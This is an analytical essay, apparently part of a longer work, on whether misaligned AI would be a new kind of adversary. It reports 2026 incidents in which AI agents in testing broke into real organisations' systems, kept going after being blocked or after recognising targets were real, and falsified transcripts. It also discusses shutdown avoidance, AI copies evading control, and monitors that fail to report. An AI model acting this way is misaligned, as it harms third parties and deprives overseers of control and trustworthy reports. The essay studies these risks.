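After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

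In these tests, Claude was instructed to find a hidden flag in a fictional company's network and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring were off, although the models had been through their normal safety training.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The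 third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the target was real.

Irregular found a similar case in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

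Anthropic notes that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop, and cautiously suggests that more advanced models may behave better. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern in AISI's simulation. Three incidents in different settings can't establish a trend, and a single test of one company's models is only slightly stronger evidence, so it is too early to say whether progress in AI makes this behaviour rarer.

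### Ordinary accidents

These incidents can be read as engineering failures. OpenAI set impossible tasks, put thousands of agents on a shared service, and restarted the test two days after finding that agents had taken over that service. AISI left internet access open. Anthropic gave its models false information about where they were. All three had turned off protections that would normally apply. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. Security researcher Bruce Schneier takes a related view of the AISI cases in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calling them "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner did not want.

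People had also set the general aim by asking the agents to hack. The agents attacked outsiders to get a better score. If a firm hires a locksmith to test one door and he breaks into the house opposite to look for clues, he has done wrong, but the firm also chose the job and failed to supervise him.

Testers can reduce the risk of such accidents by removing impossible tasks, closing off the internet, and watching runs as they happen. AISI has begun to make such changes. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in its products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but even a much smaller reduction would be useful.

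The circumstances of the Hugging Face attack were less unusual than this reading assumes. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. But at least a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had already been passing messages in May. Testing without safeguards is not unusual either, because developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. Their most capable and least familiar models will therefore keep running without safeguards.

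Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were, rather than an accident. That is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, in which the victim went to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models were responsible.

### A technology that supplies its own attacker

The other reading focuses on what the agents did after the mistakes. In July 2026 they chose their own victims, divided the work, and kept going after their developer had blocked them. In accidents such as Bhopal and Tenerife, the equipment did not choose whom to harm or look for ways around attempts to stop it. OpenAI itself calls the July attack the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. In the espionage campaign against some 30 organisations the year before, people had chosen every target.

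These cases therefore differ from anything in the history of chemistry, biotechnology, aviation and computer worms, because the technology itself was the attacker and no person chose the victim. They remove one objection to the strong version of the argument, that nothing of the kind had ever happened. OpenAI described the models' actions in its announcement as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions also fit the definition of misalignment used here, since neither the developer nor any user intended the models to break into Hugging Face.

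These cases support the rest of the strong version much less. The agents gathered passwords and administrator rights, but they did so to raise a test score, and the investigators saw no sign that they wanted power beyond the test. They mostly tried to mislead a scoring program. The Mythos 5 agent did deceive people, though it may not have known they were real. The METR investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse if it had helped their score, so the absence of more serious harm may reflect what the task rewarded rather than any limit the agents observed.

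The two readings explain different parts of what happened. Human error explains why the attacks began, and would do so even if the agents had been far more dangerous. It doesn't explain why closing one route failed to stop them, or why several invented people argued to a maintainer for the same piece of code. A company that treats all of this as an accident will repair the faults it knows about, as OpenAI did on 5 and 6 July.

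No one yet knows how often such attacks happen. The known cases come from organisations that were running hacking tests, kept full records and chose to publish. Anthropic's cases went undiscovered for up to three months, and the company found them only because another company's agents had been caught.

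## Whether a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and a new kind of one

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to raise a test score, but the strong version of the argument from an optimizing adversary depends on an AI system whose own, more lasting objectives set it against people. Critics doubt that developers are likely to create such a system. They also point out that powerful organisations with their own objectives already exist, and that humanity has so far survived them.

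### Rare failures and the search that finds them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks anyone building advanced AI needs a security mindset, the habit of designing a system on the assumption that an intelligent opponent will look for its flaws. He explains why in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), using the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input.

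There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If inputs arrive at random, each has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad, so a program that receives a billion a second will typically run for about 10²²⁹¹ seconds before it fails. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But someone who understands the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

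Yudkowsky thinks the search matters more than the hostility. Any process that selects strongly for some result can push a system into states its designer never imagined, even if nobody wishes the designer harm.

He calls blocking every attack one can imagine "ordinary paranoia". A programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt it, hide the key, and then encrypt the key too. But a flaw that exposes one hidden key will probably expose the next. A better design stores only the output of a one-way function for each password. The computer can use this output to check a password but can't recover the password from it, so a thief who reads the file still has no passwords to type in. By this standard, OpenAI was practising ordinary paranoia in July 2026 when it blocked the routes its agents were known to have used.

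Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. For instance, instead of guessing how fast a system might improve itself overnight, they can make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval. Above all, they should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and rely on it to fail.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, concedes that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. No real computer could run AIXI, but the example shows how an objective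 can lead to conflict without containing any ill will.

### Training does not think back

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objected that computer security is an unusual field and a poor model for AI alignment, because security is hard only when people attack. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, since attackers switch to whatever still works. Pope argued that an alignment technique that gives an AI decent values 99% of the time doesn't lose its effectiveness this way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, will not change its own tendencies to defeat the technique.

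He accepts that users attack AI systems, but in those cases he sees the user as the adversary. He wrote that ChatGPT isn't trying to trick itself into breaking its own rules. He also doesn't think an AI has to withstand every possible trick to be safe. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt its values.

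Pope grants that an already misaligned AI would be an intelligent opponent, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. But he denies that this possibility makes today's work on AI values a contest with an enemy. He thinks the aim should be to avoid creating hostile minds. Yudkowsky shares that aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve than Pope does.

The 99% comparison holds for wear, but the remaining 1% matters more than Pope suggests. If 100 separately trained systems each had an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance that at least one had them would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers could discard the failures they recognised, but the kind of system Carlsmith worries about, one that behaves well only while under test, would be hard to recognise.

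Training can also defeat a defence without any reasoning, as natural selection did with Charles Ofria's simulated organisms. His test determined which organisms survived, so any that wrongly passed it multiplied. Training can likewise favour models that wrongly pass a safety check if passing it affects their score.

Pope believed that developers had already made enormous progress in getting systems to learn what their trainers mean. He cited experiments in which a language model had to learn a rule from ambiguous examples. With little prior training on general text, the model tended to learn a superficial shortcut, but with much more it tended to learn the grammatical rule. One reader agreed that training is neutral, but saw it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. The reader thought most combinations of data and scoring rule would produce a misaligned system, which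 would then act as an intelligent adversary. The two disagree about how precisely developers must choose the data and scoring rule to get an aligned system, and no comparison with computer security can settle that.

### A learner cleverer than its trainers

The essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) tries to find an opponent in the training itself. The argument runs as follows.

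1. People who train an AI system rely on assumptions, for example that it can't learn harmful behaviour from its data.
2. A superintelligence would be a better learner than its trainers.
3. If one of their assumptions is false, the system can therefore discover this, or discover something that follows from it.
4. So if an assumption is false, the trainers would be better off with a weaker learner.
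5. The trainers are then in an adversarial situation, because they want the system to behave as though the assumption were true while training makes it better at acting on the truth.

A shorter version, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, describes trainers who delete something dangerous from the data. A clever enough learner might use the remaining data to work out what was missing.

The 2024 essay describes an experiment to show that a search can go wrong without an enemy. The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of insects for low numbers of adults. Some populations bred less, as one might expect, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. The essay also describes a hypothetical superintelligent programmer whose trainers reward good code and penalise any security holes they find. If it writes a program with a hole they can't detect,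 they give the program full marks and so teach the programmer to write holes of that kind.

A commenter objected that a false assumption can be dangerous even if the system never detects the error, as with a badly designed reactor. A system that did detect it might do nothing, or might tell its operators. The reply was that these assumptions are about the learner itself, such as the belief that a system trained only to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans. The reply doesn't explain why a system that discovered the mistake would exploit it.

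Step 5 is also weaker than it seems, because the argument doesn't establish that training contains an agent that opposes the trainers. The driver of a car with faulty brakes would be better off with a less powerful engine, but the car is not an adversary, so Pope's objection stands on this point.

The imagined programmer is a bigger problem for his claim that alignment techniques don't wear out. If the trainers installed a better code checker and kept training, they would start rewarding code with whatever holes the new checker missed. The search for ways past the checker would continue as the checker changed, much as it does with a human attacker, although nobody with opposing aims would be conducting it. OpenAI's admission that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for unauthorised access suggests that this can happen in practice. Trainers therefore have good reason to use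 methods from computer security wherever their checks influence the training, even if they never expect to face a hostile AI.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

If training supplies no opponent, the strong version relies heavily on its premise that power helps with almost any objective. Several researchers have tried to put that premise on a mathematical footing. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that their results fall well short of what the case for catastrophe needs. He separates these claims:

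- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last one leads to catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

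One of the earliest theorems comes from a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions. A superintelligent agent moves resources between the regions to maximise total value by its own standards. The agent will strip a region it is indifferent to whenever that lets it gain more elsewhere, and will strip even a region it cares about when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

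In their simplest illustration, each region is a row of bits, and the agent values 1s more highly in some regions than in others. It can destroy a 1 in one place to get the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. Suppose, with made-up values, that a 1 is worth one point in the region where people live and three points elsewhere. Each transfer out of the human region then gains the agent two points, so it keeps making them. If its designers make a 1 in the human region worth five points, the same transfer loses two points, and the agent instead destroys 1s in the other regions to create them in the human region.

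Thorstad objects that the theorem gives designers no reason to choose the low value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that even a high value wouldn't give people what they want, because human preferences are complicated and the agent would still remake the region in its own way. They are right that valuing a region is different from valuing what its inhabitants want for it, but Thorstad is also right that this claim comes from outside the mathematics. His own remedy has a similar gap, because it depends on designers being able to get a powerful system to value the right thing, which the two sides dispute.

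Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) instead asked which actions would be best under "most" ways of assigning rewards. In a simplified example, an agent can either accept being shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18, even though no reward is given for survival itself.

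But designers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem would be more worrying if it covered the rewards they are likely to choose, and Thorstad says showing that would take a separate argument. The theorem is also mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without trying to rule anyone.

Thorstad also objects that designers could fix some of the modelled threats quite easily, for example by making the agent averse to risk, and that the modelled agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. He notes that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. That is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. Thorstad does distinguish moral understanding from moral motivation, and breaking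 in for a test score is very different from wanting to disempower humanity, but the attack is evidence that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral motivation.

Tarsney (2025) uses the mathematics of decision-making to reach a milder verdict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction. The theorems make it plausible that a misaligned system would often have some reason to gain power, but they don't establish how likely people are to build a system that would act on that reason at humanity's expense.

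### Known and conditional adversaries

We know that some people want to commit mass murder, because attackers like Asahara have existed. Anyone assessing chemical terrorism can therefore start by asking what such people could do, whereas with a hostile AI one first has to ask whether it will exist.

Estimates of the risk from a hostile AI can depend mostly on whether developers will create one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hostile group with the means to attack and a hostile AI would each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they existed. If the group is known to exist, the risk from it is 10%. The risk from the AI is 10% multiplied by the chance that developers create it, so someone who puts that chance at 1% gets a risk of 0.1%, while someone who puts it at 50% gets 5%. These estimates differ by a factor of fifty before accounting for any defences. One person's estimate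 can also change a lot over time, as Carlsmith's more than doubled in about a year.

A conditional danger can still be large, as this one would be if Yudkowsky were right about how hard alignment is. But developers could prevent a hostile AI from coming into existence through better training, whereas airport security can't stop people from wanting to kill.

Developers might not know whether they had succeeded in aligning a model. They could act as though they had failed, which is roughly what Shah and colleagues recommend when they propose treating the model as an untrusted insider. If the model is harmless, those precautions waste money and slow useful work, but a developer can remove them later.

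### Whether the same argument condemns corporations

A critic can also argue, without mentioning terrorists or hijackers, that the strong version proves too much. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the case for an AI catastrophe to three steps.

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because such systems are economically valuable.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify good goals or how to instil them reliably, while harmful goals can look useful for a while.
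3. Such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

She then applies the same argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, because their owners want results. Nobody knows how to give a corporation human values, and one that tries only to maximise revenue may serve its customers well until it is strong enough to harm society openly. A large corporation can also do far more than any individual, which should help it gain more power. The same three steps therefore lead to the conclusion that corporations will probably ruin the future. Grace admits that a couple of the supporting reasons, such as those about machine learning, don't carry over, but she doesn't think they are essential.

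Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. A defender of the original case might say that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace answers that the case should then have included these differences, so that it applied to AI and not to corporations. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but doesn't see how anyone could think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

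Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, AI safety researchers, replied to her that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. Those staff only partly share the company's aims and are hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI to have no such limit, because people will keep wanting harder things done. For example, if one party wins elections with an AI that places advertisements well, its rival will need a better one. Eventually, they argue, some of the tasks people give AI will be harder than overpowering humanity.

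Size also helps a corporation with only some kinds of work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rates corporations as superhuman at tasks that many people can do in parallel, but not in general at tasks they can't divide up. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's distinction between faster minds, better minds, and large groups of minds working together. Corporations are closest to the third, although Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful than any existing organisation.

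One commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply doubted that greater ability must lead to a takeover. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably have done it with far fewer. Yet no soldier today could take over even a small city alone, because other people have modern weapons too. Soldiers who plan a coup together often fail because they can't trust each other. AI systems might similarly keep each other in check unless they colluded. The attack on Hugging Face shows that collusion is a real concern, although the agents didn't always work together smoothly.

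### Governments, and the people inside organisations

Another of Grace's critics thinks she chose the wrong organisations. If the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest danger, they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Several governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Corporations may seem safe partly because governments don't let them own nuclear weapons. The East India Company, which faced fewer restrictions, ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men by 1803.

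This weakens Grace's objection, which depends on the parallel conclusion being false. Corporations are clearly not about to destroy humanity, but it is less clear that governments won't. Still, the comparison doesn't fully support the three steps, which are supposed to make a terrible future very likely. In some 5,000 years, no government has ruled everyone or lasted for ever. The critic finds it unclear which side the record of governments supports.

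Carlsmith had already addressed the comparison in a footnote to his 2021 report. Human organisations can do much more than individuals at some tasks, but they "remain constrained by human abilities, and guided by human values". Jenner and Treutlein describe much the same limit on ability. Values limit organisations differently, because a company that set out to kill everyone would need the help of employees who would be among the victims, and some of them would refuse or warn others. Aum's leaders guarded against this with the secrecy that deprived them of so much expertise.

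Values restrain organisations less when the victims are outsiders. Governments have repeatedly found enough people to carry out massacres, and the East India Company found enough to conquer its neighbours. The restraint is strongest against plans that would harm everyone, including the people carrying them out, which are the plans that matter for human extinction.

Grace is therefore right that something isn't a new kind of adversary just because it has goals and is more capable than any one person. A misaligned AI would be new if it could outdo organised humanity and didn't need people to carry out its plans. Carlsmith notes that a corporation with no humans in it would lack the usual limits. A company could also lose those limits gradually by replacing employees who might refuse an order with AI agents that wouldn't.

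## What an AI's own optimizing would add

A company staffed by AI agents might be a new kind of opponent, but people would still attack each other whether or not anyone built one. To find what a misaligned AI would add, we have to subtract the harm that people would do anyway, with or without AI to help them. For any technology, that harm is roughly a product of five factors:

expected harm from people = people × share with the motive × share of those with the ability × chance of success × harm per success

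Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in 100,000 of 10 million people wants to commit mass murder, and that one in 100 of those could make a serious attempt. If a tenth of attempts succeed and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths. Tripling any factor triples the total, and if any factor is zero, the total is zero.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models lone attackers who try to start an epidemic with a longer product of this kind. AI help mainly raises the factors for ability. He sets no AI threshold for motive, but he notes that AI could make bioterrorism more salient, and his summary table doubles the share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try.

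Chemistry increased the harm a small group could do, and biotechnology could increase it much further through contagion. Attackers who could fly used airliners to kill thousands, though they started with only small knives. The internet let more people reach a given victim because attackers no longer had to be in the same country. These technologies may have inspired a few attackers, but the motive usually came from religion, politics, money or illness.

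AI used by human attackers changes the same factors. Amodei's disturbed loner already has the motive, so a chatbot that taught him virology would raise the share of motivated people who have the ability. An AI that talked people into violence would raise the share of people with the motive, as ordinary propaganda already does.

A misaligned AI doesn't belong among the people in the first factor, so its harm needs a separate term:

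expected harm from misaligned AI = systems in use × chance that a system acts against people × chance of success × harm per success

The risk from an AI's own optimizing would remain even if everyone were peaceful, because the motive comes from the AI. It equals the total risk minus what human attackers would cause anyway with the technology available to them, including AI. The two risks add up for harms that can recur, but they overlap slightly for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If people had a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe and a misaligned AI had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%, so the AI would add nine percentage points.

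The added risk could also be zero. Britain's National Protective Security Authority treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary for malicious behaviour by employees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this model to AI and notes that the risks from a scheming system may never materialise if it lacks motivation. The paper also warns that people and AI could do harm together, knowingly or not, and such cases don't fit neatly into either term.

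If a misaligned system existed, it might be harder to stop than an equally skilled person for five reasons. Its copies could fail together, it might need no accomplices, threats might not deter it, it could adapt after release, and it might already be inside the defender's systems.

### Copies that fail together

As Carlsmith notes, people can duplicate an artificial system much more easily than a brain. A flaw in a trained model is therefore present in every copy. In a made-up example, 1,000 unrelated people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, whereas 1,000 copies of a model share a single 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes them all attack.

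| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies sharing one possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of attackers | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no attackers | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more attackers | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 attack | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The average number of attackers is the same, but ten or more attackers are about 9,000 times as likely with the copies. The copies would also probably have fewer recorded incidents, which makes a record with few incidents less reassuring.

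Most of the evidence for such shared failures concerns mistakes, not attacks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. Using models from several providers may help less than expected, because language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

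*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether this holds outside finance. It also notes that the problem predates language models, since trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value in the Flash Crash of 2010. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways. Even when models make the same mistake about stock prices, that is very different from sharing an aim that conflicts with people's.

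Copies of one model don't always behave alike. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only about a fifth of its runs at AISI, whereas most of the agents that shared a message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those were different models in different tests, but the contrast suggests that communication was a large part of why the agents acted together.

The best reply to the example is that people communicate too. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to 100 groups of ten, and each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding to attack together. The expected number of attackers is still one, but the chance of ten or more is now about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), roughly a hundred times the chance for the copies. Al-Qaeda's 19 hijackers were a group of this kind. The copies are therefore more dangerous only for attacks with more participants than human groups usually have.

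Developers can also inspect and correct all the copies at once, whereas an employer has to vet 1,000 people one by one. If a test catches the flaw nine times in ten and the developer then repairs it, the chance of a mass attack falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But a flaw that makes the model behave well during tests would survive in every copy.

The power of AI copies also depends on more than their number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that every copy needs computing power, energy and maintenance, that useful work may depend on permissions and local information, and that copies may not coordinate reliably.

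### Working without accomplices

A person who wants to do great harm usually needs help, and helpers may refuse or inform the police. If each member of a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot of 20 people stays secret 36% of the time and a plot of 100 people less than 1% of the time. Aum kept its inner circle to about a dozen, so it couldn't use the expertise of anyone outside it. An AI whose copies shared its aims could have a large workforce without taking that risk.

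The calculation is less favourable to the AI if its copies don't reliably share its aims, and at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. A larger obstacle is that people still provide the electricity, cooling and repairs that computers need. The AISI agent that tried to get harmful code into an open-source project also needed approval from a maintainer, who refused. A misaligned system could try to recruit people, as Shah and colleagues suggest, but it would then face the same risk of betrayal as a human plotter.

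Some people need no accomplices either. The co-pilot Andreas Lubitz killed 149 others by himself, and the anthrax attacker probably worked alone. But they could do only as much as one person can. An AI would gradually stop depending on people as robots and other AI systems took over the work that keeps it running.

### Threats and bargains

The threat of prison deters many would-be attackers, but an AI can't be imprisoned. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that other penalties would also do little to deter a capable, misaligned AI under present law. The company that owns an AI is free to delete or retrain it, and will want to replace a misaligned system with one that serves the company better. If the AI already expects this, a threat to shut it down for bad behaviour adds "no marginal disincentive", just as a state can't deter a prisoner already condemned to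 death by threatening something worse.

They model the conflict as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. The AIs' payoffs are below, and the humans' payoffs mirror them.

| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores humans | 3,000 | 0 |
| AI attacks humans | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the AI gets more by attacking whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. "Attack" here includes retraining an AI as well as destroying it.

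A legal right not to be shut down would not reliably solve the problem, because the AI would have little reason to trust people to honour it once doing so went against their interests. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Trade benefits both sides, and a long series of small deals could make peace worth more than a successful attack. To use made-up numbers, if peace were worth 3,000, a successful attack were worth 5,000, and trade added 300 a year, peace with trade would be worth more than the attack by the seventh year. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it in proportion to its offences.

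Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Trade also gives no protection against an AI so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human work. A weaker AI might use its earnings to become that powerful, so they would forbid it from improving itself without human oversight. They would also deny AIs a right to reproduce, because many copies that coordinated easily could undo the incentives for peace.

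In the model, both sides expect the worst of each other. But the threat of shutdown would still deter an AI that valued staying in use and could do so by behaving well. Trade appeals only to an AI with aims that last for years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working towards a test score in runs that would soon end, so they would probably have had little use for property.

Those agents did respond to one threat, the prospect of an automated scorer catching them if they cheated openly. They held back from open cheating and broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. The threat led them to commit a larger offence than the one it deterred, as fear of a police raid had done with Aum.

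Prison can't deter human attackers who intend to die. Societies have long been able to live with this problem because such attackers are rare. If a widely used model had aims that punishment couldn't influence, attackers who can't be deterred might no longer be rare.

### Adapting after release

Carlsmith argues that an AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to stop it. An AI that does seek power may look for a way around those people. Unlike WannaCry, it could adapt without a person rewriting it, as OpenAI's agents already have. Arresting the person who started it would not necessarily stop it from looking.

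But an AI can adapt only while it has a computer to run on. OpenAI ended its agents' search by stopping the test, and nobody can stop an epidemic that way. What an agent learns during a run usually disappears afterwards unless it leaves notes for other agents, as the OpenAI and AISI agents did. Developers can therefore limit adaptation by keeping agents apart and erasing what they leave behind.

This control depends on the AI staying on machines that its developer can switch off. Salib and Goldstein consider the possibility that a misaligned system would copy itself across the internet to prevent a shutdown. Each copy would need computing power that somebody was paying for, so owners might notice the theft and stop it. But they would have to find every copy, and a surviving copy could learn from how they had found the others.

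### A place inside the defender's systems

Companies give AI agents passwords, customer records and permission to change software, because the agents can't do much useful work without them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares such agents with employees who misuse their authorised access. A misaligned agent would already have the access its job required, so it wouldn't need to break in first as an outside attacker does.

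Insiders such as Lubitz are a familiar danger, but an AI insider could hold more of the defender's jobs at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses the same model to write its software, defend it and test it for weaknesses. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, it may do so in all three jobs.

Suppose three checks each miss a tenth of attacks. One attack in 1,000 gets past all three if their misses are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attacks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for people who apply to several firms that use one model. Applying to another firm helps them much less than it would if the firms made independent mistakes. The danger is greater if the checks are done by misaligned AI monitors, which, as Shah and colleagues note, might choose not to report another system's bad behaviour.

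Shah and colleagues also make the best counterargument. They expect AI systems to do more specialised jobs than human employees, so a company could restrict each system's access more tightly. An agent that translates invoices doesn't need to see the payroll. Software can also record everything an agent does, which few employees would tolerate. But OpenAI's agents got out through a package store that they were allowed to use, and some of them falsified their own transcripts. Restrictions also become harder to maintain as companies give agents broader jobs, since an agent that runs a department needs access to most of what its manager could see.

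### The cases compared

Every feature in the table appears in at least one case without AI. The 1977 influenza had four of the five, though it had no aims or plans. The Hugging Face attack is the only case in which copies of a technology planned together, adapted and needed no human accomplices. No one has tested whether threats of punishment could deter AI agents like these, and the entries for the worms and the espionage campaign are guesses about governments that deny involvement or have never faced trial.

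| Case | Copies acted together | Needed no accomplices | Punishment unlikely to deter | Technology adapted by itself | Attacker started inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by natural selection | No |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No | Probably | Unknown | No | Probably |
| 11 September 2001 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
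| Germanwings, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | No | Probably | No | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | No | Probably | No | Partly, through accounting software |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Yes | No | Probably | Partly, under human direction | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes | At OpenAI, but not at Hugging Face |
| Pressure on a software maintainer, 2026 | No | No | Untested | Yes | No |
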